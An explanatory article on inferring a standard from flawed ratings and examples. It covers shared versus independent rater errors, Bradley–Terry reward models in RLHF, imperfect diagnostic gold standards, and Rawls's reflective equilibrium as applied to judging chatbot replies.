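# Learning a standard from imperfect ratings and examples

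## What it means to learn a standard from flawed evidence

Learning a standard from imperfect ratings and examples is a problem in statistics and machine learning. Someone needs to know which answers are correct, how good a piece of work is, or how a task should be done, but can't look up the truth. They have only judgements, some of which are wrong, and records of people doing the task, sometimes badly. Developers of AI systems face this problem whenever they train or test a system on work that no program can mark. Doctors faced it earlier, when they had to evaluate a new diagnostic test against an older, unreliable one.

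Suppose a company has 1,000 chatbot answers to medical questions and no answer key. It pays three nurses to act as *raters*, marking every answer right or wrong. An AI model can also be a rater. The company wants to learn the *standard*, which here is whether each answer really is right. In other cases, the standard might be a quality score or a way of acting. If the company records nurses answering patients' questions themselves, each recording is a *demonstration*, and some will be poor. For fifty of the answers, the company might also pay specialists to search the literature and debate until they settle whether each answer is right. This gives each of the fifty a *trusted label*, which everyone accepts as right but which costs too much to obtain for all 1,000.

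The standard, the rating and the score are different things that are easy to confuse. If a chatbot recommends the wrong dose in four confident paragraphs, its answer is wrong by the standard. The rating is whatever a nurse marked on the day, and two of the three nurses may well have marked the answer right because it reads well. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, warns that raters may mistake length for helpfulness and may reward confidence in a wrong answer. The score is a number that a model computes after training on many such ratings. The model can score answers that no nurse has seen, and if nurses tended to mark long, confident answers right, it will score the next one highly too. Collecting more ratings usually brings the score closer to what raters would say, but whether it also brings the score closer to the standard depends on what kinds of mistakes the raters make.

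### Errors that cancel and errors that do not

An *independent error* is a mistake that one rater makes regardless of what the others do, such as misreading a decimal point. A *shared error* is one that several raters make for the same reason, such as having trained on an outdated guideline.

If each nurse is wrong about 20% of the answers and all their errors are independent, a majority vote of three is wrong on 10.4% of answers, and a vote of nine on 2.0%. This is an example of Condorcet's jury theorem, from 1785, which says that when voters are better than chance and err independently, the probability that the majority is right approaches 1 as the jury grows. Now suppose each nurse is still wrong about 20% of the answers, but half of those errors are shared, so that every nurse is wrong about the same 100 of 1,000 answers and errs independently on the other 900.

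| Raters voting | Majority wrong, all errors independent | Majority wrong, half of errors shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | 10.4% | 13.1% |
| 9 | 2.0% | 10.1% |
| Very many | close to 0% | 10% |

Agreement among raters is a poor guide to whether their errors are independent or shared. With independent errors, the three nurses are unanimous on 52% of the answers, and 1.5% of those unanimous verdicts are wrong. When half the errors are shared, they are unanimous on 73%, and nearly 14% of those verdicts are wrong, so a manager who looked only at agreement would prefer the team whose unanimous verdicts are less reliable.

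The same thing happens with numerical ratings. Write the rating that rater $i$ gives as

$$r_i = q + b + e_i,$$

where $q$ is the true quality, $b$ is a bias that all the raters have in common, and $e_i$ is rater $i$'s own error, which averages out to zero. If $q$ is 6, $b$ is 1 and the individual errors have a standard deviation of 2, then four ratings average about 7, give or take 1. Four hundred ratings average 7, give or take 0.1. The extra 396 raters have bought a more precise wrong answer.

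Many people can make the same mistake about an ordinary fact. Most people think Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania because it is large and historically important, but the capital is Harrisburg. MIT News' *Better wisdom from crowds* uses this example to explain why a simple majority vote can fail. Polling another thousand similar people would not correct the error.

AI raters share a great many errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine language models from seven model families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or neither. The truth for each of 1,000 items was the majority label of 100 people. Kohli then computed how many independent voters the panel was worth, using a formula from survey sampling:

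$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi},$$

where $k$ is the number of judges and $\bar\phi$ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, that comes to 2.18. The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, against 71.8% for the best single judge and about 94% in a simulation where the judges voted independently. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong on 9.1% of items; independence would predict about 0.02%.

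This experiment treated the majority vote of 100 people as the truth, which probably inflates some of the error figures. Where people split, a model marked wrong may only have disagreed with most of them, and a mistake that most people made would count as correct. But Kohli also found an effective panel size of 2.0 on RewardBench, a set of paired answers with fixed correct choices, so the ambiguity of human labels can't be the main explanation. The models have since been superseded, though similar results keep turning up. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that missed a multiple-choice question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though for 98.4% of the questions at least one of the 15 had the right answer.

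Some shared errors can be detected without an answer key. If several models accept both a statement and its negation, they share an error. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) counts the contradictions that models have in common to get a minimum figure for their shared error. This method misses shared errors that are consistent. People who believe that Philadelphia is the capital, and answer every related question accordingly, never contradict themselves. *JABER* (2026), a procedure for checking labels, therefore keeps two explanations of any agreement open as judgements come in: that the label is correct, and that the judges share a bias.

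### From comparisons to a trained system

Marking answers right or wrong requires a right answer. There may not be one for a tactful refusal or a clear explanation, and it is hard to say what a "7 out of 10" would mean. It is easier to say which of two answers is better. *Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) starts from such comparisons. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) traces the method to a meeting of economics, philosophy and optimal control, and explains that developers use preference data as a proxy because they cannot write down precisely what people want from a model's outputs. The usual procedure has three steps and begins with a language model that can already follow instructions.

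1. The model writes two answers to the same prompt, and a rater picks the better one. Developers repeat this for a large number of prompts.
2. Developers fit a *reward model* to the choices. This is a second model, usually a language model with a modified output, which reads a prompt and an answer and returns a single number.
3. The first model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely.

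No person needs to look at the answers in the third step. Some methods skip the separate reward model and adjust the system directly from the comparisons, and in others an AI makes the choices. But people still make some of these choices. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 lists "preference selection" among the tasks for which the company engages crowd workers.

The usual tool for the second step is the *Bradley–Terry model*, which dates from 1952. It gives every answer a score $s$, and makes the probability that a rater prefers A to B depend only on the difference:

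$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}.$$

The right-hand side is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If A scores 2.0 and B scores 0.5, the gap is 1.5 and the probability is 0.82, so about 82 raters in 100 should pick A. A gap of 0 gives a probability of 0.50, and a gap of 3 gives 0.95.

Fitting the model reverses this calculation, working from raters' choices to scores. If 75 raters in 100 prefer A to B, the odds are 3 to 1 and the gap is $\ln 3$, or 1.10. If raters prefer B to C by 2 to 1, that gap is $\ln 2$, or 0.69. The two gaps add up to 1.79, so the model predicts that A will beat C about 86% of the time, although no rater has compared them. For a reward model, the scores come from a neural network, and training adjusts the network to make the raters' choices as probable as possible by minimising $-\ln P(\text{chosen} \succ \text{rejected})$, summed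 over all the pairs. If A scores 1.5 higher than B, a rater who picks A adds 0.20 to the total and a rater who picks B adds 1.70, so choices to which the model gave a low probability affect the scores most.

Independent errors shrink the gap between two scores, but shared errors can reverse it. Suppose careful raters would prefer A to B 90% of the time, a gap of 2.20, and real raters click the wrong button at random one time in ten. They will then pick A 82% of the time, and the fitted gap will shrink to 1.52, with A still ahead. Now suppose A is true and short, B is false and long, and 70% of raters choose the longer answer. The fitted gap is then 0.85 in favour of B. Ten thousand more comparisons will estimate that gap more precisely, and the third step of RLHF will then train the system to write answers like B.

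The formula also assumes that a single number per answer can account for people's choices. Lambert doubts this in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* because preferences drift, depend on framing, have many dimensions and, on complicated questions, can be circular. If most raters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores will reproduce those preferences. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, defends the formula only as a local approximation, not as a description of human values.

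Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) show in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that when the assumption fails, the fitting procedure returns the scores whose predicted choices come closest to the real ones, weighting each pair by how often it appears in the data. Closeness here is measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. So when preferences don't fit the model, the scores depend partly on which pairs someone chose to compare. They also prove that the model fits when, for each prompt, the winning answers and the losing answers come independently from two separate sources. A developer can arrange that by using one generator for good answers and another for bad ones, but ordinary human comparisons don't guarantee it.

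### Where the problem came from

Much of the older vocabulary comes from medicine. Doctors judge a new diagnostic test by comparing it with the best one available. They call that test the *reference standard* or, since about 1979, the *gold standard*, by analogy with money. Claassen (2005), in *The gold standard*, takes "standard" here to mean an "authoritative or recognised exemplar of quality or correctness". An authoritative test can still be wrong, and for some conditions only an autopsy gives certainty.

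Lim, Wannapinij and colleagues (2013), in *Using a Web-Based Application to Define the Accuracy of Diagnostic Tests*, show with a small calculation how an imperfect gold standard can make a better test look less accurate than it is. In their example, 100 of 200 people are ill. Neither the gold standard nor the new test ever raises a false alarm, but the gold standard catches 80 of the ill and the new test catches 95. The gold standard declares the other 120 people healthy, and the new test flags 19 of them. These 19 are counted as false positives, although all of them are ill. The new test's *specificity*, the share of healthy people it correctly clears, therefore appears to be 84% when it is really 100%, and a hospital might throw out the better test. Researchers did once discard a blood test for melioidosis, a bacterial infection, after comparing it with bacterial culture. Its specificity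 had appeared to be 73%, but Lim and colleagues put it at about 95% and estimated that culture misses more than a third of cases.

That calculation assumes the two tests err independently. If the new test missed exactly the same 20 patients as the old one, it would look perfect. Ignoring the flaws of a reference standard can therefore make a new test look either worse or better than it is, as *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* notes.

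The practice is now also used in testing AI. For *Critical Care–Specific vs General-Purpose Large Language Models*, three senior specialists independently diagnosed each intensive-care case. Where they agreed, their diagnosis became the gold standard, and a wider panel settled the rest. Their agreement on the main diagnosis was high (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance), and the study took this as confirmation that the gold standard was reliable. The figure shows that the doctors were consistent with one another, but it would be just as high if all three made the same misdiagnosis.

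In 1979 the statisticians Dawid and Skene published a way to estimate each rater's error rates without an answer key, and a year later Hui and Walter published a similar method for diagnostic tests. The study of demonstrations began separately with *inverse reinforcement learning*, which Ng and Russell set out in 2000 as a way to work out what goal would explain someone's observed behaviour.

### What the data can determine

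All of these methods depend on whether the quantity they estimate is *identifiable*, which means that unlimited data, together with the stated assumptions, would leave only one possible answer. If it isn't identifiable, more data of the same kind can't settle the answer. In the Bradley–Terry model, for example, scores of 2.0 and 0.5 predict the same choices as scores of 102.0 and 100.5, because the formula uses only the gap between them. The level of the scores is therefore not identifiable, and comparisons can establish that A is better than B without showing whether either is good enough to use.

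When two diagnostic tests are given to one group of patients, there are four possible combinations of results. Their proportions must add up to one, so the data supply three independent numbers. But there are five unknowns: the share of people who are ill and, for each test, how often it catches the ill and how often it clears the healthy. Three numbers cannot determine five unknowns, however many patients are tested. Hui and Walter added a second group with a different rate of illness, which supplies three more numbers but only one more unknown, for a total of six numbers and six unknowns. Using three tests on a single group also works, with seven numbers and seven unknowns.

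The second arrangement has the same form as the company with its three nurses. Lim and colleagues apply it to three radiologists who assessed 1,692 asbestos workers for thickening of the lining around the lungs. If radiologist A's verdicts count as the truth, B catches 52% of cases and C catches 60%. If all three can be wrong, the estimates are 63% for B, 74% for C, and only 75% for A. This method needs no answer key, but it works only if the radiologists' errors are independent given the worker's true condition. Lim and colleagues advise choosing tests that detect a disease by different biological routes to make that assumption plausible. Three radiologists looking for the same sign hardly fit that advice, and a case too faint for any of them to see would not show up in the estimates.

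The common bias $b$ in the earlier equation also cannot be determined from the ratings alone. If the ratings of an answer average 7, a true quality of 6 with a bias of 1 fits them as well as a true quality of 7 with no bias. Adding more raters of the same kind would not show which is correct, but a trusted label of 6 for that answer would. Researchers have proved similar limits for more complicated standards.

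## Deciding what the standard is when it is a moral or practical ideal

Whether a drug dose is correct doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. But developers also want AI systems to be tactful, fair and kind, and it is often unclear what would make a rating of these qualities wrong. Someone has to decide what the ratings are evidence of before anyone can count the errors in them.

Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that her mother died three weeks ago, and asks whether she should agree to let her sister clear out the house this weekend. Reply A praises her courage and assures her that there is no wrong choice. Reply B is also kind, but suggests asking the sister to wait, because they can't undo a clear-out. Of 100 raters, 70 prefer A. The chatbot's company could be aiming for any of four standards, and it would check each differently.

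| Standard | Further check | Possible result | Mistaken votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fact: which reply leaves such users less distressed after six months | Follow up users who received each reply | Users who received B do better | The 70 for A |
| An expert consensus | Ask ten bereavement counsellors | Eight choose B | The 70 for A |
| What the population prefers | Poll a larger random sample | 68% choose A | None, apart from misclicks |
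| What people would judge with more information, time and impartiality | Give 40 of the raters the user's history and the sister's side, and ask again after a week | 24 choose B | Probably the 70 for A |

All four results could be true at once, and a reward model trained on the original votes will score A higher whichever standard the company intended. Collecting more votes helps only if the company wants to know what the population prefers. With 100 randomly chosen raters, the margin of error on the share who prefer A is about nine percentage points, and with 10,000 it is about one.

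*Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li, 2026) draws on an old distinction between *revealed preferences*, which people show in their choices, and *ideal preferences*, which they would have if they were rational and informed. A rater's click is a revealed preference. Li also follows the philosopher Iason Gabriel in treating preferences, instructions, interests and values as separate targets. For example, the bereaved woman may have asked for a yes or a no, but want reassurance and have an interest in keeping her mother's letters.

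The hardest of the four standards to determine is what people would judge under better conditions, because nobody can observe those judgements. Moral philosophers have long tried to infer them from the judgements people actually make.

### Rawls's procedure

In *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (1951), the American philosopher John Rawls asked whether there is a reasonable method for deciding whose interests should come first when interests conflict. He began by defining a competent judge as someone who has at least normal intelligence, knows what an average intelligent person knows about the world, and knows the facts of the case. Competent judges are also reasonable, which includes looking for reasons on both sides and allowing for their own prejudices, and they can imagine other people's interests as if they were their own.

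A judge's competence can't depend on the verdicts they give. Rawls later argues that certain principles are reasonable partly because competent judges seem to follow them, which would be circular if he had picked the judges for following them. A company makes this mistake if it dismisses the raters who disagree with its draft guidelines and then cites the remaining raters' agreement as evidence for them.

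Competent judges can still judge badly when they are frightened or ill-informed, so Rawls keeps only their *considered judgements*, which meet seven conditions. The judge must be safe from reprisals and must not stand to gain from the verdict. The case must be a real conflict of interests, preferably an ordinary one. The judge must have looked into the facts and given everyone concerned a hearing, and must feel certain of the verdict. Competent judges must agree about similar cases at different times. If a third decide one way, a third decide the opposite way and a third don't know, Rawls discards all those judgements. Finally, the judge must not have reached the verdict by consciously applying a moral principle, because such a verdict can't test that principle.

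Most ratings of AI systems would fail several of these conditions. A crowd worker who spends ninety seconds on the bereaved woman's message hasn't heard from the sister, and the woman may be fictional. If the worker follows a written guideline, the ratings can show whether people find it clear, but they are not evidence that it is right. In *Reflective Equilibrium: Individual or Public?*, Baderin uses a similar point to argue that philosophers should test their theories against the public's judgements about cases, because philosophers' own judgements are already influenced by their principles.

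Rawls then looks for an *explication*, a set of principles that would lead any competent person who applied them to the same judgements, case by case. The principles should be few, and ordinary people should be able to understand them. They need not have caused the judgements. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971, revised 1999), Rawls compares finding such principles to writing a grammar. Native speakers can tell which sentences are well formed without being able to state the rules, and a linguist looks for rules that sort sentences the same way.

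Suppose we have twelve considered judgements about what to say to bereaved people. The principle "say whatever comforts the person most" matches eight of them. "Comfort the person, but never with a falsehood" matches eleven. In the remaining case, the judges approved of telling a man that his father had died without pain, although the hospital record showed otherwise.

Rawls allows that the twelfth case may be an error in the data, whereas a statistician fitting a curve would count it as an error of the model. When the judges see the conflict, they may come to feel that their judgement was wrong and the principle right, perhaps because they learn that the man later read the record and felt betrayed. Ideally they can explain the mistake, for example by a false belief or a narrow bias, but Rawls doesn't insist on this. If they still approve of the lie after thinking it over, the principle needs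 an exception or a replacement. A principle also gains support when competent judges come to accept it after free discussion, and when it settles cases that had puzzled them.

In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls treats some convictions, such as the injustice of racial discrimination, as "provisional fixed points" that any theory must fit. He is much less sure how a society should distribute wealth, and hopes the theory will guide him on that question. When the theory and his judgements conflict, he sometimes changes the theory and sometimes withdraws a judgement, until the two agree. He calls this state *reflective equilibrium*, and a new case or argument can upset it.

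People who consider only principles close to their existing opinions reach a *narrow* equilibrium, which is little more than those opinions with the inconsistencies removed. To reach a *wide* one, they must also consider rival principles and the arguments for them, and they may change their minds completely. Nobody can consider every possible argument, so Rawls regards wide equilibrium as an ideal to approach. He also declines to say whether each person has only one equilibrium, or whether different people would reach the same one. The judgements people start from and the order in which they consider arguments may affect which equilibrium they reach, so this method may not identify the standard.

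### Ideal observers

Another way to define the standard is to describe a perfect judge. In 1952 the American philosopher Roderick Firth proposed that calling an act right means that any *ideal observer* would react to it in a certain way, roughly with approval. Firth's observer knows every non-moral fact, can imagine all of them vividly, has no personal stake or passion, and is consistent. Kawall notes that many philosophers have read David Hume and Adam Smith as holding theories of this kind.

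This observer resembles Rawls's competent judge without the human limits. But Rawls describes people whom someone could find and question, and he treats their verdicts as evidence. Firth's theory is about what would make a verdict correct, and his observer is hypothetical. A company can only make its raters more like the observer and see how their verdicts change. Suppose 70% of them prefer reply A when they have read only the woman's message, 55% when they have also read her earlier conversations, and 40% when they have heard from the sister as well. This trend doesn't show that a fully informed observer would choose B, because one more fact, such as that the landlord wants the house back on Monday, might reverse it.

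Whoever describes the observer also has to make moral choices. Rawls considers a spectator who sympathises with everyone so completely that all their desires become its own. This spectator would add the desires up, as utilitarians do, and accept one person's loss whenever others gained more. Rawls objects that this ignores the separateness of persons. He prefers an *original position*, in which people choose principles of justice without knowing whether they will be rich or poor. They are impartial too, but Rawls argues that they would refuse to trade away anyone's basic liberties for a larger total. So asking what impartial raters would say doesn't define a standard until someone decides what kind of impartiality is meant.

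### Whether coherent prejudice stays prejudice

In a society where everyone believes that a grieving man should keep his feelings to himself, the judges may be confident, gain nothing from their verdicts and agree with one another year after year. As far as anyone there can tell, their judgements meet all of Rawls's conditions, and the principle that men should be reserved fits them perfectly. Rawls expected individual quirks to cancel out over many judges and cases, as independent errors do. But this belief is an error that all the judges share, so it doesn't cancel out, and the principle only makes it more systematic.

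Weissbord's *Rawlsian Relativism and Background Theories* brings together three philosophers' versions of this objection. Richard Brandt held that firmness alone gives a moral conviction no better standing than a fiction, and asked why one coherent set of fictions should be better than another. He suggested that the search for equilibrium might be "no more than a reshuffling of moral prejudices". R. M. Hare thought that Rawls and like-minded readers could mistake "a cosy unanimity" for the truth, and that a theory tested against people's moral opinions belongs to anthropology. Peter Singer asked why anyone should trust common moral judgements, when they may come from dead religions or from customs that once helped a group to survive.

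The best-known reply is Norman Daniels's, in *Wide reflective equilibrium and theory acceptance in ethics*. Daniels argues that judgements and principles must also fit a third set of beliefs, background theories, which include theories about human psychology and society. These theories add nothing unless they have some support besides the judgements that the principles already fit. In the imagined society, the theory that men feel grief less deeply is worthless if people believe it only because men hide their grief. But a year-long study finding that widowers who hid their grief fared worse would be independent evidence, and could upset the equilibrium. For the same reason, Lim and colleagues advise using diagnostic tests that detect a disease by different biological routes. Knight, in *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium*, adds other people's beliefs as a further check on prejudice.

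Some critics think this reply makes the method too accommodating. Singer points out that many people would divert a runaway trolley to save several lives but would not push a large man off a footbridge to do it. He attributes the difference to evolution, since our ancestors could kill at close quarters for millions of years but could not kill by throwing a switch. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* explains that a follower of Rawls can accept Singer's theory as a background theory and discount the reaction to the footbridge. Singer thinks a method that can absorb any criticism in this way is close to empty. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon concedes much of this, but notes that the method does rule out declaring a class of judgements justified before the process begins, or excluding a class of considered judgements from it.

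Other defenders make a more modest claim. O'Neil, in *On Rawls' Justification Procedure*, argues that objectivity in ethics, as in science, requires only a rational procedure for justifying principles, and that any such procedure must appeal to a consensus at some point. The comparison with science is only partly reassuring, because a measurement can contradict a scientific consensus. Ronald Dworkin values coherence because a community that acts on its convictions should follow principles it can state publicly and apply consistently. Weissbord replies that sincere conviction doesn't show that the principles are true. The criticism is fair, but a company that wants its chatbot to treat similar users alike can use coherent principles even if nobody can show that they are true.

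Reflection may not remove errors in judgement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a 2015 study by Schwitzgebel and Cushman in which the order and wording of cases swayed professional philosophers' judgements, and neither reflection nor expertise on the topic reduced the effect. Filtering out uncertain judgements can make matters worse. The encyclopedia gives the example of someone with far-right commitments who also feels a faint, uncertain sympathy for equality. Rawls's requirement of confidence would discard the judgements that might have corrected the others. Companies that delete low-confidence ratings run the same risk.

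Wide reflection can probably expose a prejudice that rests on a mistaken factual belief or conflicts with something else the people who hold it care about. If a prejudice does neither, the people who share it cannot tell it from a sound conviction.

### What AI developers should aim at

RLHF skips most of this procedure. Developers collect choices from people who may be neither informed nor impartial, and fit scores to those choices. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) calls the outlook behind this practice *preferentist*. According to the paper, preferentists model people as roughly maximising the satisfaction of their preferences, treat this as the standard of rationality, and want AI systems to satisfy one person's preferences or the combined preferences of many.

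Part of their criticism concerns how the models account for mistakes. Many systems assume that people are *Boltzmann rational*, which means that the probability of a choice $c$ rises with its expected utility:

$$P(c) \propto \exp\left(\beta\, \mathbb{E}[U(c)]\right).$$

The parameter $\beta$ measures how reliably people choose what is best for them. With two options, this is the Bradley–Terry formula with the utility gap multiplied by $\beta$. If A's utility exceeds B's by 1, people choose A 50% of the time when $\beta$ is 0, 73% when it is 1 and 95% when it is 3. As long as $\beta$ is above zero, the better option is always the more popular one, so the formula can't represent a mistake that most people make. If 70 of 100 raters choose reply A, anyone using the formula has to conclude that A is better by the raters' own standards. Real people make systematic mistakes, and adding known biases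 to the model helps only with the biases someone has thought of. A theorem by Armstrong and Mindermann, discussed later, shows that preferring simpler models of human choice doesn't solve the problem either.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also doubt that preferences are basic. They think people construct preferences from reasons and values, and may have no settled way to weigh one value against another. A rater might find reply A more comforting and reply B more honest, and have no view on how much comfort to give up for more honesty. Clicking on the preferred reply doesn't record this conflict, and a single score can't represent it.

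They would instead align an AI system with norms that suit its social role and that the people it affects have negotiated and agreed on. For a general-purpose chatbot, the norm would be the ideal of a good assistant. A company might then ask raters "Which reply better respects the user's right to decide?" and "Does either reply say anything false?" instead of "Which reply do you prefer?" These questions are narrower, and a rater can answer them even when the answer goes against their personal taste.

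Roles can differ even within one workplace. In Li's example of a hospital, nurses may focus on holistic care and speaking up for patients, while physicians may focus on diagnosis and treatment. Pooling their ratings would combine two coherent standards into one that neither profession holds. Li also cites a 2024 study by Bergman and colleagues, in which participants from historically disadvantaged groups in the United States discussed rules for AI systems that differed from the developers' rules.

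Norms based on roles reduce the problem but don't remove it. Someone still has to infer the norms from what stakeholders say, and stakeholders may agree on a prejudice, as Hare feared. Li warns that groups with the time and organisation to take part in such negotiations may get more of what they want. But a role limits what people need to agree on. Two people with very different views of death may both accept that an assistant shouldn't pressure a bereaved woman into a decision she can't undo.

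Pattison (2025), in *The Non-Ideal Turn in AI Alignment*, questions whether developers need a picture of the ideal. Political philosophers who do *ideal theory* try to describe perfect justice before deciding what to do, while those who do *non-ideal theory* start from present injustices and try to reduce them. Pattison argues that RLHF belongs to non-ideal theory. Raters say which of two answers is better, developers fix the worst harms, and the system improves even though nobody has described a perfectly just AI. He takes this success as evidence against philosophers who think progress requires an ideal to measure it by. He expects ideal theory to be useful again, as a supplement, for long-term planning, positive duties and alignment across cultures.

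People can often recognise an improvement without being able to describe perfection, but their sense of what "better" means can be mistaken. A series of revisions can also go wrong even when each one looks like an improvement. Suppose a company revises its reply to the bereaved woman ten times, making it slightly warmer each time, and raters prefer each version to the previous one by 60 votes to 40. Raters who see the first and tenth versions side by side may still prefer the first, because the tenth has become cloying. Preferences can be circular, as Lambert pointed out, and comparing distant versions directly is an easy way to check for this without defining an ideal.

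Yang (2026), in *Negative Ontology of True Target for Machine Learning*, goes further and assumes that no true target exists objectively "as a universally accessible object". Yang replaces the single correct label with several inaccurate ones, each capturing part of the matter. Experts, machine-learning practitioners and non-experts produce these labels together, which Yang calls "Democratic Supervision". Yang applies the approach to marking bicycle lanes in street photographs, taking the role of a non-expert.

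Yang's wording combines two claims, that there is no true target and that nobody has full access to one. The second claim is weaker, but it is often correct and is enough to justify collecting several kinds of label. The first is hard to believe about bicycle lanes, which a city either has or hasn't marked out. It is also hard to reconcile with calling the labels inaccurate, since a label has to be inaccurate about something. The first claim is more plausible for the reply to the bereaved woman, but accepting it means nobody can say that all the contributors share an error, because there is nothing for their labels to be right or wrong about.

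### When disagreement is a difference of values

Whether a minority vote is an error depends on the standard. If the company wants to know what the population prefers, the 30 people who chose reply B have made no mistake. If it wants to know which reply leaves users less distressed, one side is wrong, whatever its values. It is harder to tell when the standard is what people would judge under better conditions, because those conditions would resolve some of their disagreement but not all of it.

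A company can try to separate the two by improving the conditions under which raters judge. Suppose it gives all 100 raters the woman's history and the sister's side of the story, and asks them again a week later. Thirty of the 70 who had chosen A now choose B, probably because they had been missing a fact. The other 40 stay with A. If they can explain accurately why others prefer B, and still think that comfort matters more three weeks after a death, their disagreement looks like a difference of values. Raters who keep switching from week to week may have no settled view.

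Persistence alone doesn't prove that values are the cause. The 40 may all believe that practical talk harms mourners, and no one has yet given them evidence on that point. One test is to ask whether they would switch on learning that users do better with reply B. Someone who would switch is making a prediction, which may be false, while someone who would still choose A is expressing a value. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Scanlon recommends a similar inquiry when two careful people reach different equilibria. They should look for where they diverged, whether in their starting judgements, in later revisions or in the principles they considered, and ask who chose better there. If neither finds fault with the other's choices, Scanlon accepts that both views may be equally justified.

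Firth's theory leads to a different conclusion because it defines "right" as what every ideal observer would approve of. *Absolutist-Dispositional Meta-Ethics and Genuine Moral Disagreement* (2022) defends the theory as a way to explain how people can truly disagree about morality, rather than each reporting a personal attitude. Under this definition, someone who calls an act right and someone who denies it are contradicting each other, and one of them is mistaken. But if some ideal observers would favour reply A and others reply B, neither reply has the approval of every ideal observer, and anyone who calls either one right is mistaken.

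When raters differ in their values, averaging their ratings can produce a standard that nobody holds. The earlier equation for ratings assumed one true quality $q$ for each answer. If the raters belong to groups with different standards, it becomes

$$r_i = q_{g(i)} + e_i,$$

where $g(i)$ is the group to which rater $i$ belongs and $q_{g(i)}$ is the answer's quality by that group's standard. The common bias $b$ is left out here for simplicity. Suppose half the raters prize candour and would give reply B a 9, while the other half prize comfort and would give it a 3. The average is 6, a score that none of them would give. Rawls's requirement of stability would throw these ratings out, which is safer than averaging them but discards the information that there are two groups.

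With enough ratings and some way of telling the groups apart, a company can estimate each group's standard, but it can't learn from the ratings which one its chatbot should follow. Sometimes it doesn't need to choose, because the chatbot can ask the woman whether she wants comfort or advice. But her answer settles only how the chatbot should speak to her, not what should happen to the house, because her sister has an interest in that too.

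## Which properties raters can judge directly

Once a company has chosen a standard, it still has to find questions that raters can answer. Suppose the chatbot's reply to the bereaved woman includes the deadline for applying for probate. Any reader can tell whether the reply answers her question, but checking the deadline takes a few minutes of searching. A counsellor might notice that the reply encourages her to see her sister as an enemy, but most people wouldn't. Whether she will regret the clear-out depends on what happens next month. A rater who has to give the reply one score out of ten must account for all of this.

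| What the rater needs | Examples of properties | Typical mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Only the text | Refusal, format, repetition, grammar | A slip of attention |
| Time to check | Factual accuracy, faithfulness to a document, whether a citation supports a claim | Accepting what sounds right |
| Training | Whether a treatment plan is sound, whether comfort reinforces a distorted belief | Not noticing that there is anything to judge |
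| Later events | Whether the advice worked, whether the user became less distressed | Guessing |

Slips of attention are mostly independent, so extra raters help with the first row. Further down the table, raters who can't see the property tend to judge by the same outward signs, such as length or confidence, and so make the same errors.

Citations illustrate the difference between the first two rows. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026), people were less likely to choose a response whose in-text citations didn't match its reference list, which they could see by scrolling down. To learn whether a source supports a claim, they would have had to open it. *Search Arena* (2025), an analysis of people's choices between AI systems that search the web, found that irrelevant citations raised a response's chances of being chosen almost as much as supporting ones (weights of 0.27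 and 0.29). Users of a similar platform for scientific questions did prefer relevant, correctly attributed citations, according to *SciArena* (2025). But in *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), only one of ten domain experts set out to verify the citations a system gave them, and the others found wrong ones only by chance.

### Ten kinds of error

In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) measured how well crowd workers judge different properties. They chose ten types of error that a rater could mark as present or absent: harmful content, bad grammar or spelling, behaving like a person or offering to do things a chatbot can't, repetition, refusing a reasonable request, wrong format, irrelevance, factual error, misrepresenting the request, and self-contradiction. The 900 outputs were news summaries, product descriptions and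 how-to guides, written by four language models or taken from the reference texts in the original datasets. One group of crowd workers marked the errors, and a different group gave each output an overall score from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important.

Raters agreed most about refusal (0.94 on Gwet's AC1, a chance-corrected measure of agreement) and least about factual accuracy (0.64). Hosking and colleagues then estimated how much each type of error lowered the overall score. Refusal lowered it most, while factual errors and misrepresentations of the request lowered it much less. Four types had no measurable effect, but these occurred in fewer than 1% of outputs, so we can't tell from this experiment whether raters care about them.

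Asking about facts separately didn't fully solve the problem. In some pairs, Hosking and colleagues replaced one output with the same model's response to a different prompt. A summary of the wrong article is irrelevant but no less accurate about the world, and the instructions told raters to judge facts regardless of the request. Raters gave the swapped output a lower score over 97% of the time, so they were paying attention. But they also marked it more often as factually wrong and as self-contradictory. The researchers suspect that raters quickly form an impression of the whole response, which then influences their answers to narrower questions.

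In a second experiment, the same four models and a fifth trained with RLHF wrote 1,500 outputs, some under hidden instructions to sound authoritative, cautious, complex or simple. These instructions might change the true number of errors, so the researchers checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves. The table gives the share of outputs with factual errors, excluding refusals.

| Tone | According to crowd workers | According to the authors |
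|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Unaltered | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowd workers ranked the three tones for accuracy in exactly the opposite order to the authors, so a company that chose a tone using the workers' ratings would have picked the least accurate one. Cautious outputs contained fewer errors, perhaps because they tended to be shorter and to make fewer claims, but the crowd workers judged them the least reliable.

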